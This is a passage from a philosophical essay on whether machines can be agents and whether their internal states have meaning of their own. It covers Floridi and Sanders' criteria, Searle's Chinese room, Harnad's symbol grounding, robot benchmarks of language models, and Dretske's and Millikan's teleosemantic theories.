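- **The single game.** The observer sees the board after each turn and the result. Menace is interactive, because it receives moves and makes them, and autonomous, because its choices are not fixed by anything the observer can see. But one game cannot reveal a change in how it chooses, so it is not adaptable.
- **The tournament.** The observer sees a long series of games and can show statistically that Menace's way of choosing changes. It is now adaptable as well, and therefore an agent.
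- **The whole system.** The observer also sees the boxes, the beads and the operator's instructions. The instructions never change. Only the numbers of beads change, and these are part of the machine's state, so Menace is not adaptable and not an agent.

The third description is the kind of redescription that posed a problem for Kagan and colleagues, whose condition for agency also depends on rules that change. Floridi and Sanders can accept both the second and third descriptions, because each is correct at its own level.

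They treat software the same way. An email filter that learns what its user wants to read is an agent at a level that includes the incoming and filtered mail but not the code. Floridi and Sanders consider that the appropriate level for most users, who can't read the code of the programs they use. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, by Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, separates the user's view from the designer's to examine who is responsible for what such a program does.

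A present-day coding agent can work much like Menace, with notes in place of beads. Its language model may have fixed parameters, but the program can save notes about a failed attempt in a file and read them at the start of the next session. The user finds that the agent no longer makes the same mistake, so at the user's level its rules have changed. An engineer who can see the file and the parameters finds a fixed procedure working on different notes.

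### Agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders deliberately leave beliefs, desires, understanding and other mental states out of the three criteria, because observers have no guaranteed access to them and a test should rest on what observers can see. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* points out that the criteria also omit goals, and adds a fourth condition to cover goal-directed behaviour. Floridi answers that one could easily add goals, but that machines would satisfy the condition just as people do, and that a level of abstraction without goals makes it easier to analyse groups and institutions.

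This is very different from the standard account of action, since Menace is an agent at the tournament level although it has no reasons for its moves. Wong (2025) complains that many writers, including Floridi, assume that artificial systems can act. The complaint is unfair to the 2004 paper, which argues for its criteria at length. But the criteria specify only how a system's states and rules must change, and someone who thinks that actions need reasons can still ask why such changes should count as acting.

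Floridi (2023) goes further in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, arguing that AI has separated the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent. He argues that large language models work statistically on the form of texts, not their meaning, and so do not think, reason or understand. Yet they often succeed and can learn to do better, unlike a sea wave, which also makes a difference to the world but can't learn to make a different or better one. He returns to the idea in a chapter of *Esto no es inteligencia* (2026). The abstract of his lecture at Moritz College of Law, *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, says that AI systems also act without intention.

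The 2004 paper says that an agent need not have mental states, and it deliberately avoids the question of whether machines have any. Floridi later claimed that today's machines have none. The three criteria can't support that claim, because a system could meet them with or without a mind. He therefore needs other evidence, and some of what he offered in 2023 is out of date. ChatGPT had failed to name the only daughter of Laura's mother, and language models struggled with simple mathematics, but later models answer such riddles and do advanced mathematics. His remaining argument is that a system that works on the form of a text cannot grasp its meaning, which is a much older dispute about computers.

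Floridi also argues that machines can succeed without intelligence because people adapt the environment to suit them. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, written for a discussion of his work, illustrates this with a dishwasher, which cleans plates as well as a person does because it works inside a closed box built for the purpose. The explanation is convincing for dishwashers and for robots in specially designed warehouses, but less convincing for a program that finds a fault in code written long before such programs existed.

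Critics have questioned both halves of "agency without intelligence". Striano, in *Can artificial agents act?*, observes that whether solving problems counts as intelligence probably depends on the definition of intelligence. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* disputes that language models lack intelligence but doubts that they are agents, and would call something an agent only if things can be "up to" it.

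The third premise of the argument from sensing to moral agency is that responding and learning of the right kind amount to intentionality in an artificial sense. At the tournament level, Menace responds, learns and is an agent, and we can tell this without deciding whether its beads are about anything or whether it wants to win. On this view, a machine can be an agent without being intentional in either sense of the word. The premise could still be true, but a machine passing the test for agency is not evidence for it. Floridi and Sanders do not need the premise, because they argue directly from agency to a "mind-less morality" that judges machines by the good or harm they do.

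It is less clear whether Floridi would now reject the premise. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) reports that he distinguishes artificial agency from biological purposefulness, mechanical determinism and human intentionality. That distinction allows for non-human intentionality, whereas the lecture's denial of any intention seems to exclude at least artificial purposes.

### Whether agency is only in the description

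If Menace is an agent for its opponent but not for its builder, agency may seem to belong to descriptions rather than machines. A company could then make its program a non-agent for its users by publishing the code. The same difficulty arises for people if scientists could observe a brain in enough detail to show that every change in a person's habits followed by fixed rules from the brain's state. The person would not be adaptable at that level either.

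Floridi replies that having many levels does not make every choice of level equally good. People can compare two analyses directly if both use the same level. They can also rank levels by how informative and coherent the resulting models are, how much the models explain and how well they agree with the data. People choose a level for a reason, and others can question that reason. Most things are not agents at any level; Floridi's example is the magnetic strip that holds a knife to a kitchen wall.

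Part of this reply is clearly right. A mapmaker's choice of scale determines whether a map shows footpaths, but not where the footpaths go. Similarly, an observer can choose to watch a whole tournament, but that choice doesn't determine whether Menace's results improve.

The ranking of levels is more of a problem. The whole-system level is more informative than the tournament level, and it explains why Menace's results improve. It seems to be the better level by Floridi's own standards, but Menace is not an agent at that level. He could say that the tournament level is better for an opponent who can't open the boxes, but then whether Menace is an agent depends on what someone wants the description for. Lucas argues that no level of abstraction is natural. Floridi could accept that, since he needs only better and worse levels, but he would have to give up any suggestion that a machine is an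 agent regardless of anyone's purposes.

This does little harm when the aim is to predict what a machine will do. It matters more for moral judgments, because someone injured by a machine would not expect its status to depend on who had read the code.

### The octopus's arm

The criteria may also be too broad. Figà-Talamanca explains in *From AI to Octopi and Back* that about three-fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its arms. When an arm fetches an object, its own nerves, not the brain, determine where it bends. Its suckers distinguish food from other things by touch and chemical traces, and a severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. Figà-Talamanca concludes that the arm is interactive and autonomous, and that it is also adaptable because it seems to store patterns of movement that the octopus has learned.

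But Figà-Talamanca denies that the arm is an agent. When an arm attached to an octopus grasps food and carries it to the mouth, it is fetching. A severed arm might make exactly the same movement, with the same nerve activity, but without a mouth nothing would make the movement fetching rather than inspection or a meaningless twitch. Figà-Talamanca thinks AI systems are in the same position. The software in a self-driving car calculates routes, but this is part of driving only because a person in the car has decided to go somewhere.

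A defender of the criteria could question whether the arm is adaptable. An arm that bends in different places for different objects may be following one fixed rule, and Figà-Talamanca acknowledges that the storage of learned patterns in the arm is a hypothesis. The octopus's brain, not its arm, stores memories of what it has touched. It would be much stronger evidence of adaptability if an isolated arm changed how it responds after repeated trials.

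The argument about fetching is also weaker than it looks, since a taxi driver goes where the passenger asks but still does the driving. Something can also be an agent while being part of another agent. Floridi and Sanders count companies as agents, and companies are made up of people. Figà-Talamanca considers a similar case, a ship's crew, whose separate tasks make full sense only as parts of a voyage, and answers that an observer can still describe each sailor, but not a compass, as doing something intentionally.

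With this answer, the objection no longer depends on context. The arm lacks what Figà-Talamanca calls functional unity, the capacity both to generate goals and to pursue them. It pursues goals it doesn't generate, and the brain may generate goals but can't pursue them alone, so only the whole octopus has functional unity. Figà-Talamanca adds that functional unity need not, in theory, involve intentionality, so Floridi and Sanders could adopt it and still leave mental states out. It would be a much stricter requirement than the goal-directed behaviour that Floridi says machines already show.

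### Where a robot begins and ends

An octopus has a fairly clear boundary because its arms and brain belong to one living body, but a robot's boundary may be unclear. For example, a warehouse robot could carry its own cameras and motors while a central computer plans its routes. Every night, the computer could pool the records of all the robots in the warehouse and revise their driving rules.

A single robot observed for one shift is interactive and autonomous but not adaptable, because its rules stay the same until the next update. The robots and the computer, observed together for a month, meet all three criteria. At that level the agent is the whole fleet, and a single robot is more like an arm. But the fleet didn't give itself the goal of moving parcels. If an agent must also generate its own goals, the boundary has to expand to include the company, so the agent is no longer just a machine.

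Figà-Talamanca faces the same question about a self-driving car that heads for a charging station when its battery is low. Figà-Talamanca denies that this is self-preservation, though it may look like it, because the AI system preserves the car and not itself. This matters because some theories of agency require self-preservation. The denial is correct if the software alone is the candidate for agency. But Figà-Talamanca treats the whole octopus as the agent, not the brain that controls it. If the whole car is the candidate, it does help to keep itself going by looking for a charger, although engineers gave it that goal.

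## Whether sensors give a machine's symbols a meaning of their own

When a self-driving car heads for a charging station, some state inside it varies with the battery's charge. Floridi and Sanders's criteria apply to the car whether or not that state is about the battery. Anyone who thinks the car is intentional in a sense of its own must also claim that the state is about the battery for the car, and not only for the engineers who read it. The best-known argument against saying this of any computer dates from 1980 and already addresses the suggestion that sensors would make the difference.

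### A man in a room with Chinese symbols

Searle's example in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) was a program by Roger Schank that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. People who hear the story can infer that he didn't eat the hamburger. Schank's program could give such answers too, because it stored general information about restaurants, and some supporters of artificial intelligence concluded that it understood the stories.

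Searle tests this by imagining that he does the program's work himself:

1. He sits in a locked room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese.
2. People outside pass him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. He can follow the rules by looking only at the shapes of the symbols.
3. They pass him a third batch, with more rules, which tell him what symbols to hand back.
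4. Unknown to him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the rules the program.
5. In time, he follows the rules so well, and they write them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, and he answers those just as well, but he understands the English stories and doesn't understand a word of the Chinese ones. He has everything the program could give a computer, so a computer running the program understands nothing either. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding, or for intentionality in general.

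Searle accepts that machines can think, since he holds that brains are machines. He thinks an artificial machine could also have intentionality if it duplicated the relevant causal powers of a brain, perhaps with a quite different chemistry. He denies only that its program could give it intentionality.

One common answer, the systems reply, is that the man is only part of a larger system, which includes the rules, the scratch paper and the symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responds that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

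That response assumes that a man who understands nothing can't be carrying out a process that understands something. This assumption, though natural, isn't obviously true. Someone could work through a chess program by hand and produce good moves without knowing that the symbols were about chess. So a process can have features that are hidden from the person who carries it out. Searle and his critics disagree about whether understanding could be one of them.

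### Cameras and motors

The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it does something very like seeing, walking and hammering nails. Supporters of the reply say such a robot would understand, unlike Schank's computer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* links the reply to causal theories of reference, which hold, roughly, that a word stands for a thing because of causal connections between the thing and the use of the word. On such a theory, part of the problem is that hamburgers have never affected what happens in the room.

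Searle first remarks that the reply "tacitly concedes" that cognition is not only a matter of manipulating symbols, since it adds causal relations with the outside world. This is a fair point against his original opponents, who claimed that the right program was enough. But it doesn't count against the view that a machine with sensors can be intentional, because that view doesn't require a program alone to be enough.

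His main answer is to put the man inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back drive the motors, but he doesn't know this. All he receives is more symbols and more rules. He doesn't see what is in front of the robot, and he doesn't intend to move its arm. The argument has four steps:

1. A man who followed rules for manipulating symbols could do everything that the robot's computer does.
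2. He would not know what any of the symbols were about.
3. If he would not know, nothing else in the robot would, and neither would the robot as a whole.
4. So the camera and motors do not give the symbols a meaning for the robot.

Searle admits that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be rational, even irresistible, to suppose that it had intentionality. But he thinks we would stop supposing this if we learned that a formal program accounted for the behaviour. We continue to attribute intentionality to dogs, he says, because we can't otherwise make sense of what they do and because they are made of much the same stuff as we are. He would resist Dodig Crnkovic and Çürüklü's complaint about double standards in the same way. For Searle, the issue is what we ascribe to other people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do.

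A supporter of the systems reply has to deny the third step, and the robot case provides a better reason for denying it than the room did. If aboutness depends on causal connections with things, the man is badly placed to detect it, because those connections run through a camera and motors outside him. Similarly, coded messages between a weather station and a harbour can be about storms even if the clerk who relays them has no idea that they are. But the people at each end gave those messages their meaning, and if people gave the robot's symbols meaning in the same way, that meaning would be derived.

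### The Chinese-Chinese dictionary

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, accepts Searle's argument against programs but thinks the right kind of robot escapes it. He asks how symbols could have a meaning that belongs to the system using them, rather than one that depends on the meanings in people's heads. He defines a symbol system as one that combines arbitrary tokens by explicit rules, based only on the tokens' shapes, and that can be systematically interpreted as a whole.

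Harnad illustrates the problem with someone trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more Chinese. This would be very hard for someone learning Chinese as a second language. Cryptologists who decipher ancient languages manage something similar, but they already have a first language and experience of the world. Harnad thinks the task would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, and he adds in a footnote that having the entire literature of China would not change this.

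The footnote now sounds rather like a description of how developers train language models, which do write fluent Chinese. Learning from text alone has clearly gone further than "impossible" suggests. But Harnad separates performance from meaning. If symbol systems can do everything that engineers want, he says, there is no reason to demand that their symbols have intrinsic meaning. His evidence that ungrounded programs lack such meaning is weaker than it was in 1990, however. He expected them to make absurd errors, such as describing a scene competently and then failing to register that a telephone is still there after someone hangs up and leaves the room. Fluent models make far fewer errors of that kind.

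Harnad proposes to build meaning from the senses upwards, using three kinds of representation:

- **Iconic representations** are internal analogues of the patterns that objects cast on the sense organs. They allow a system to tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are.
- **Categorical representations** keep only the features that reliably distinguish horses from anything one might confuse with them. They allow a system to identify a horse as a horse. It has to learn most of these features, and Harnad suggests that a neural network could do so from examples, with feedback about their names.
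- **Symbolic representations** combine the names. If "horse" and "stripes" are grounded in this way, "zebra" can inherit its grounding from the description "horse with stripes". Someone who had never seen a zebra could then recognise one at first sight.

On Harnad's account, a camera contributes little by itself. An icon of a horse doesn't mean a horse, just as a photograph doesn't, and a name that a system reliably produces when shown a horse is only a response. Harnad criticises the view that a symbol system need only be connected to peripheral devices to see, because picking out the objects is most of the task. Names have meaning only when they combine systematically and the system can discriminate, identify and describe all the things they refer to. A machine with all human linguistic and sensorimotor abilities would pass what he calls the Total Turing Test and would be grounded in the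 world, but he says this would not guarantee that it had captured subjective meaning.

### Turning light into a signal

Harnad also has a more direct answer to the man in the robot, which depends on what sensors do. They turn one physical quantity into another, as a camera turns light into an electrical signal. Engineers call this transduction. His argument can be set out as follows:

1. The man's ignorance shows that the robot does not understand only if he does everything that the robot does.
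2. Part of what the robot does is turn light into a signal.
3. No one can turn light into a signal by manipulating symbols. A program can simulate a sensor, but the simulation doesn't respond to light, just as a simulated fire doesn't warm a room.
4. So the man must either use the robot's camera or do its job himself. If he uses it, he isn't doing everything that the robot does. If he does its job, he is looking at what is in front of the robot.
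5. So his ignorance does not show that the robot fails to understand.

Searle's third step is that if the man doesn't know what the symbols are about, then nothing in the robot does. Harnad and supporters of the systems reply both reject this step, but for different reasons. Harnad accepts it when the man is the whole system, as he is after memorising the rules, but denies that the man is the whole system when the robot has a camera.

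In a later reply, Searle says this looks like a variant of the robot reply, which he had already answered. He argues that an artificial brain must duplicate the causal powers of real brains, much as an aeroplane must duplicate a bird's power to overcome gravity but doesn't need feathers. He can accept that transduction is not symbol manipulation, but he must deny the first step of Harnad's argument, because he thinks the man needs to do only the part of the robot's work that could matter to understanding, and the camera's part could not. In *The Ubiquity of Computation*, Dietrich denies that transduction is special enough to block the Chinese room, and he thinks Searle's argument fails anyway.

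Harnad's argument may well remove an objection, but it gives no reason to think that the robot understands. It is also in tension with his own theory of meaning. The argument relies on transduction, the part of the robot that the man can't take over, but a thermometer does that too. In his theory, meaning comes from learning categories and combining names, and a computer can do both.

Harnad concedes in a footnote that if symbolic simulations of neural networks can do whatever real networks can, then networks are just a special kind of symbolic model. In that case, the man in Searle's Chinese room could do the network's arithmetic with pencil and paper without ever learning that he was sorting horses from donkeys. Harnad could answer that meaning belongs to the connected whole rather than to its parts. That answer is reasonable, but it makes his position look very much like the systems reply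 applied to a system that includes sensors.

### Derived meaning in language models

Keshet draws on both Searle and Harnad to argue that language models have only derived intentionality. The part of the argument that concerns meaning has three steps:

1. Symbols can acquire a meaning intrinsic to a system only if the system is grounded in sensorimotor or experiential interaction with the world.
2. A model trained only on text works in a closed domain, where each token (a word or piece of a word) is defined by its relations to other tokens.
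3. So whatever its outputs are about, they are about it only because people interpret them.

Keshet supports the second step with the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's view that signs are arbitrary and that their meaning depends on the differences among them. On Keshet's account, a model captures these differences without access to the things the signs stand for.

The word "closed" is too strong. People write that a bridge has shut because it has shut, so the state of the bridge affects the text and, through the text, the model. If a typed temperature can count as input from the environment, so can a sentence about a bridge. Keshet could reply that this connection runs through the writer's understanding, which is what makes the meaning derived. But someone who has never been to Peru also gets most of what she thinks about it from other people's words, and her thoughts are still her own. Harnad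 can explain how she differs from a model that has only had text. Her words for mountains and rain are grounded in her senses and "Peru" inherits that grounding, while the model has no grounded words to start from.

Many current models also take in pictures and sound, but Keshet argues that their outputs still mainly reflect statistical associations. Keshet cites studies in which such models relied mainly on text, made too little use of the pictures and sounds, and described things that weren't there.

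This argument differs from the one about text because it concerns how much particular models use an image, so better models could undermine it. They would not so easily undermine a second argument, which rests on Keshet's definition of intrinsic intentionality. Under that definition, a state must be meaningful for the system itself. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of its causal role. Keshet replies that producing the right outputs from the right inputs doesn't establish that the system's states mean anything to it. The argument doesn't exclude every possible machine, because Keshet takes no position on what intentionality ultimately consists in and allows that it may have a physical basis.

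### A language model with a robot's body

In November 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave nine general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid robot. According to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, the robot had 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head-mounted camera. The models wrote and ran code to direct it, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten tasks and could save instructions for itself. It was then tested in scenes with changed layouts and lighting.

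The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total. Whenever they moved a box onto a shelf, they did so by pressing it between the robot's palms.

These are the same models that answer questions in a chat window. When one is given a camera and a body, experiments can test how much it uses the images. Whether using them would be enough for its symbols to mean something to it is a conceptual question.

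Success in rearranged rooms suggests that the models were using the camera, but it doesn't show how much. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) measured this more directly in *Claude plays robotics*, an Anthropic report, by replacing the images with written descriptions from another model, Gemini 3.1. The change should have worsened the performance of any model that was already using the images well. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, which suggests that they had been getting little precise information from the images. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse.

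So Keshet's claim that models neglect images fits the older models better than the newer ones. The experiment probably understates how much the newer models use what the camera provides, because it compares images with Gemini's good descriptions of them rather than with no visual information.

Even the newer models had trouble with position. Berman and colleagues gave Claude Mythos Preview a cursor that it could move over the picture to check what was at a given point and how far away it was. With the cursor, its success rate on ten robot-arm tasks rose from 6% to 32%. In another trial, Claude Opus 4.6 steered a real four-legged robot down a corridor using an image with a crosshair drawn on it. It recognised a small rubbish bin, reported that the bin was to the left of the crosshair and therefore out of the way, and then walked the robot into it.

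Other tests show the same unevenness. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports that GPT-6 Astra "aced" robot tasks that called for some general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements. Its ability to do the general-knowledge tasks could come largely from text.

A body can also make tasks harder. Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* (2026) reports a test in which models had to complete 16 whole jobs in simulated workplaces. With free-floating grippers and a movable camera, Claude Fable 5.2 finished five of them, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. With the simulated body of an actual robot, which has two arms and limits on how they move, none of the nine models finished any. The models had the same information about making coffee or stocking shelves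 in both cases, but they couldn't complete the jobs within the limits of that particular body.

### Whether using the image would be enough

Searle's argument would still apply to a later model that used every detail of the image and loaded the dishwasher perfectly. The image would reach the model as numbers, and a man with enough time and paper could apply the model's rules to them without knowing that they came from a kitchen.

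Harnad's argument about transduction does not defend a simulated humanoid against Searle's objection, however well the humanoid performs. A simulation contains no light for a camera to convert into signals. A program calculates the camera's picture, along with the robot, the room and the laundry. The man in Searle's Chinese room could do all of these calculations on paper, leaving no part of the system outside him.

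A real camera is different because it receives light from the objects themselves. In September 2026, researchers connected language models to a Toyota Corolla and had them drive around a course marked out with real cones in a car park. Playtech's *Cercetătorii au lăsat GPT-6 Astra, Grok și Claude să conducă o mașină* reports that only GPT-6 Astra finished, on its second attempt and at about 1.5 kilometres an hour, and that perception was the main difficulty.

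Yet a model could in principle receive exactly the same numbers from a simulated camera as from the Toyota's, and it would then respond in the same way. Transduction may still matter, because where a state comes from can affect what it is about without affecting what it does next. A photograph of a woman is of her because she stood in front of the camera, so a computer-generated picture that matched it dot for dot by coincidence would not be of her. This supports Harnad's view that the real connection matters to aboutness, but it doesn't show that a photograph or a model understands anything.

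Developers also train many current models on pictures paired with words, which is close to Harnad's suggestion that a network should learn categories from icons and feedback about their names. Such a model is more than a symbol system with a camera attached, but it still falls far short of his behavioural test, which requires a machine to identify and describe everything its symbols refer to and to match people's sensorimotor abilities.

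Keshet's contrast between a mistaken person and a faulty thermometer also becomes harder to apply. In one of Berman and colleagues' trials, a model had to walk a real robot dog up to an overturned table marked with a blue X. The dog started out facing a glass door that reflected the table. The model, Grok 4.1 Fast, sent the dog charging at the door, and someone had to stop it. The camera had recorded the reflection accurately, so nothing was faulty, and it is very natural to say that the model mistook the reflection for the table.

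Whether the model made a mistake depends on what its internal state stood for. The state was wrong if it stood for a table ahead, because there was no table, but right if it stood only for a table-shaped pattern of light, which was there. The people who asked for the table wanted an actual table, but if their request determines what the state stands for, the state gets its meaning from them and its intentionality is derived. For the mistake to be the model's own, something other than their request has to make the state about tables. Some philosophers look for this in the function that evolution or learning has given a state.

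## Whether learning can give a machine's states their own meaning

When the robot dog charged at the reflection of a table, the model itself made a mistake only if one of its states was supposed to track tables, regardless of what the people in the room wanted. Several philosophers have tried to explain this "supposed to" without relying on anyone's intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that, in their theories, what a mental state is about depends at least partly on functions. These are natural functions, like the heart's function of pumping blood. If a machine's states can have such functions, they could be about things without an interpreter.

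### Why a thermostat's strip cannot be wrong

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that expand at different rates, so the strip bends as the temperature changes and closes a switch. Fred Dretske, who developed one of the best-known theories in this area, would say that the bend *indicates* the temperature, as smoke indicates fire. Every effect carries information about its cause, so even things without thoughts, such as smoke, can indicate something.

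Smoke also can't be wrong about fire the way a belief can. Suppose someone holds a lighter under the strip in a cold room, and the strip bends as it would in a warm room. If the strip indicates whatever reliably makes it bend, then it doesn't misrepresent the room. It indicates that the room is warm *or* there is a flame underneath, which is true. The same reasoning can explain away any apparent error.

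*Covariance II*, a chapter on Jerry Fodor's theory of content, discusses the same problem with shrews, which make people think "mouse" because they look like mice. Fodor answers that shrews have this effect only because mice do, and not the other way round. The chapter questions this asymmetry. Shrews might stop prompting the thought because looking like a mouse no longer prompted it, and then mice would stop prompting it too.

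Dretske's solution is to add a function. Feser (2010) explains this with a doorbell. If a faulty bell rings by itself, we still take the ring to mean that someone has pushed the button, because the bell's function is to signal that. The ring can therefore be wrong, but the bell gets its function from us. Dretske looked for a function that doesn't come from people, and found a candidate in marine bacteria that contain tiny magnetic particles.

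In the northern hemisphere, the particles line up with the earth's magnetic field and the bacteria swim towards magnetic north. Because the field slopes downwards there, this takes them away from surface water, whose oxygen they can't tolerate. A bar magnet held nearby can turn them round so that they swim up into the oxygen. If the particles have the function of indicating where the safe water is, the magnet has made them misrepresent it, and no interpreter was involved. L'Hôte (2009) counts this ability to explain error as the main advantage of such theories over Fodor's.

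The example depends on the biology being right. Science News' *Polar-opposite bacteria swim south in the north* reports that a northern species swims away from the pole that was supposed to attract it, which raises doubts about what the navigation is for. If the particles do something else for the bacteria, they have a different content, or perhaps none. The theory can accept this because it holds that a state's history determines what the state is about, and people can be wrong about that history.

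### A robot that learns to turn

The thermostat's strip switches on the heating because an engineer who knew how the metal bends connected it to the switch. Dretske argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that learning can take the engineer's place. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, states his conditions roughly as follows:

1. Internal states of type R correlate with some feature of the environment, E.
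2. The system learns to behave in a certain way when it is in an R-state.
3. It learns this partly because R-states correlate with E.

Butlin's example is a bird that tries pecking at red pellets, finds them palatable and learns to eat them selectively. A state of its visual system was already correlated with red pellets, but after learning, that state makes the bird peck because of the correlation. Dretske says that the state now represents red pellets, and even that the bird believes they are there.

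A robot can meet the same conditions. Suppose a robot wanders around a landing at the top of some stairs. A dark patch of carpet lies near the stairs, and beyond it is a slope too steep for the robot to stop before the drop. A light sensor on the robot's underside puts it into an internal state, D, whenever the floor below is dark. In D, it can go forward or turn. The robot loses 10 points if it falls, and nothing else changes its score.

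The robot keeps an estimate, Q, of the total reward each option will bring. Each estimate starts at zero. After each step, the robot adds ½(R + Q′ − Q) to the estimate for the option it chose, where R is the reward it just received and Q′ is the highest estimate for any option in its new situation. This is a simple version of Q-learning, the method used by a program Butlin describes that learned to play Atari games.

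- **First run.** The robot crosses the patch and receives no reward. The slope's estimate is still zero, so the estimate for going forward in D also stays at zero. Then it falls, and the slope's estimate drops to −5.
- **Second run.** It happens to cross the patch again. There is still no immediate reward, but the slope now has an estimate of −5, so the estimate for going forward in D drops to −2.5. It falls again.
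- **Third run.** The estimate for turning is still zero, which is better than −2.5, so the robot turns.

D now makes the robot turn because D occurred together with the drop. On Dretske's account, D has acquired the function of indicating the drop, even if the engineer fitted the sensor for some other purpose, such as finding a charging dock, and doesn't know that D exists. If someone later lays a black doormat in the middle of the landing, the robot will turn there too. The sensor is working correctly and the floor is dark, but there is no drop, so D has misrepresented the floor.

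Dretske himself didn't draw this conclusion about machines. According to Butlin, Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because it required learning and nothing artificial could be a product of learning. The robot seems to be a plain counterexample, because engineers built it but didn't build in the connection between D and turning.

Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning, since a second robot whose engineer had programmed it to turn in D would behave identically on the landing. One answer is that without the learning requirement, thermostats would be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds that answer unsatisfying and suggests adding that agents need autonomy in Russell and Norvig's sense, meaning some independence from what their designers knew. This is a reasonable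 condition on agency, but a state might be about something without belonging to an agent. If a newly hatched chick crouches at the sight of a hawk, it seems odd to deny that anything in the chick is about danger just because the chick hasn't learned anything yet.

### What the state's user needs

Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory can account for the chick, because natural selection can supply the function directly. It also distinguishes a sign's producer from its consumer, the individual or mechanism that responds to it, and explains the sign's content through the consumer. *Teleosemantics* (2016) applies the distinction to monkeys' alarm calls. One monkey calls and the others respond, and the call's content is the circumstance in which their response would help them survive.

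Dretske and Millikan can disagree even about the bacteria. The magnetic particles respond to the field, not to oxygen. According to *PHL471*, a set of lecture notes on Millikan's paper "Biosemantics", this suggests that on Dretske's approach the particles indicate only north, which is of no use to a bacterium. For Millikan, what matters is what the particles do for the rest of the organism. They get it away from oxygen, so they are about where there is no oxygen.

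Her approach also allows a state to be wrong most of the time. Monkeys might give the alarm at every passing shadow, but the call could still mean a predator if the few correct alarms saved enough lives. This case is harder to explain with a theory that starts from reliable correlation.

The two theories agree about the robot on the landing. The mechanism that turns the wheels is the consumer of D, and turning helps only where there is a drop. The theories would disagree if engineers had made thousands of robots with random rules, discarded those that fell, and copied the rest with small variations. After many generations, the survivors might all turn when in D, though no individual robot had learned to. D would then have a function on Millikan's theory but wouldn't meet Dretske's conditions.

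### Networks trained on pictures and text

AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned by a different method. For each training picture, it assigned probabilities to 1,000 labels, and the training procedure then adjusted its connections to make the correct label more probable. Patterns of activity that correlated with pictures of pandas came to produce the output "panda" because of that correlation. Butlin concludes that AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions.

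But Butlin doesn't accept that AlexNet is an agent, and takes the case to show that Dretske's conditions are too weak for agency. AlexNet's outputs don't affect the inputs it receives next, so it can't learn to do one thing for the sake of another. The landing robot can, since it learned to avoid the patch because of what happens later, even though nothing bad happens on the patch itself. AlexNet may have states that are about something, but it has no purposes.

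Language models may be trained only on text, which raises the question of whether they can share our concepts. In *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021), Butlin argued that a pure language model can't understand human language because it performs only linguistic tasks, but that chatbots might share our concepts. The argument relies on social externalism, the view that what people's words and thoughts are about can depend on how their community uses the words. On this view, people who know little about elms can still think about elms, and a chatbot's lack of perception would be another kind of incomplete knowledge.

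In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) extend Harnad's question about symbols to systems that compute with vectors, which are long lists of numbers. They ask whether a model's vectors can be about rain or uranium, or only about patterns in text. They answer that some vectors can be about things in the world. In the final version of the paper (2026), they base this answer on two conditions: a state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

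The first condition is easy to meet if text connects a model to the things people write about, as it did with the shut bridge.

The second condition is harder to meet, because training to predict the next word seems to reward only getting the words right. The main argument therefore appeals to later training. Suppose human judges compare pairs of a model's answers and prefer the one with fewer falsehoods, and a training procedure makes the preferred answers more probable. Internal states that help the model give true answers will then persist because they carry information about the facts. A false answer is a malfunction of such a state, just as turning at the doormat is. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) also argues that language model training meets the selection condition.

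Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough to give a model's states their own meaning. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a model trained to predict moves from transcripts of the board game Othello, with no explicit information about the board. Researchers found directions in its internal activity that encoded each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they altered this activity to flip a piece, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. The encoding evidently affected the predictions, and it seems to have developed because it improved them. But Othello has a small board and strict rules, and most text doesn't describe anything so orderly.

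Grindrod objects in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) that it would be odd if a relatively minor stage of training made the difference between meaning something and meaning nothing, since that stage isn't what makes the models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that meaning and impressiveness are separate matters, since simple organisms have states that are about things and a complicated system might have none. This seems right, because the landing robot is unimpressive and still acquired its state after two falls.

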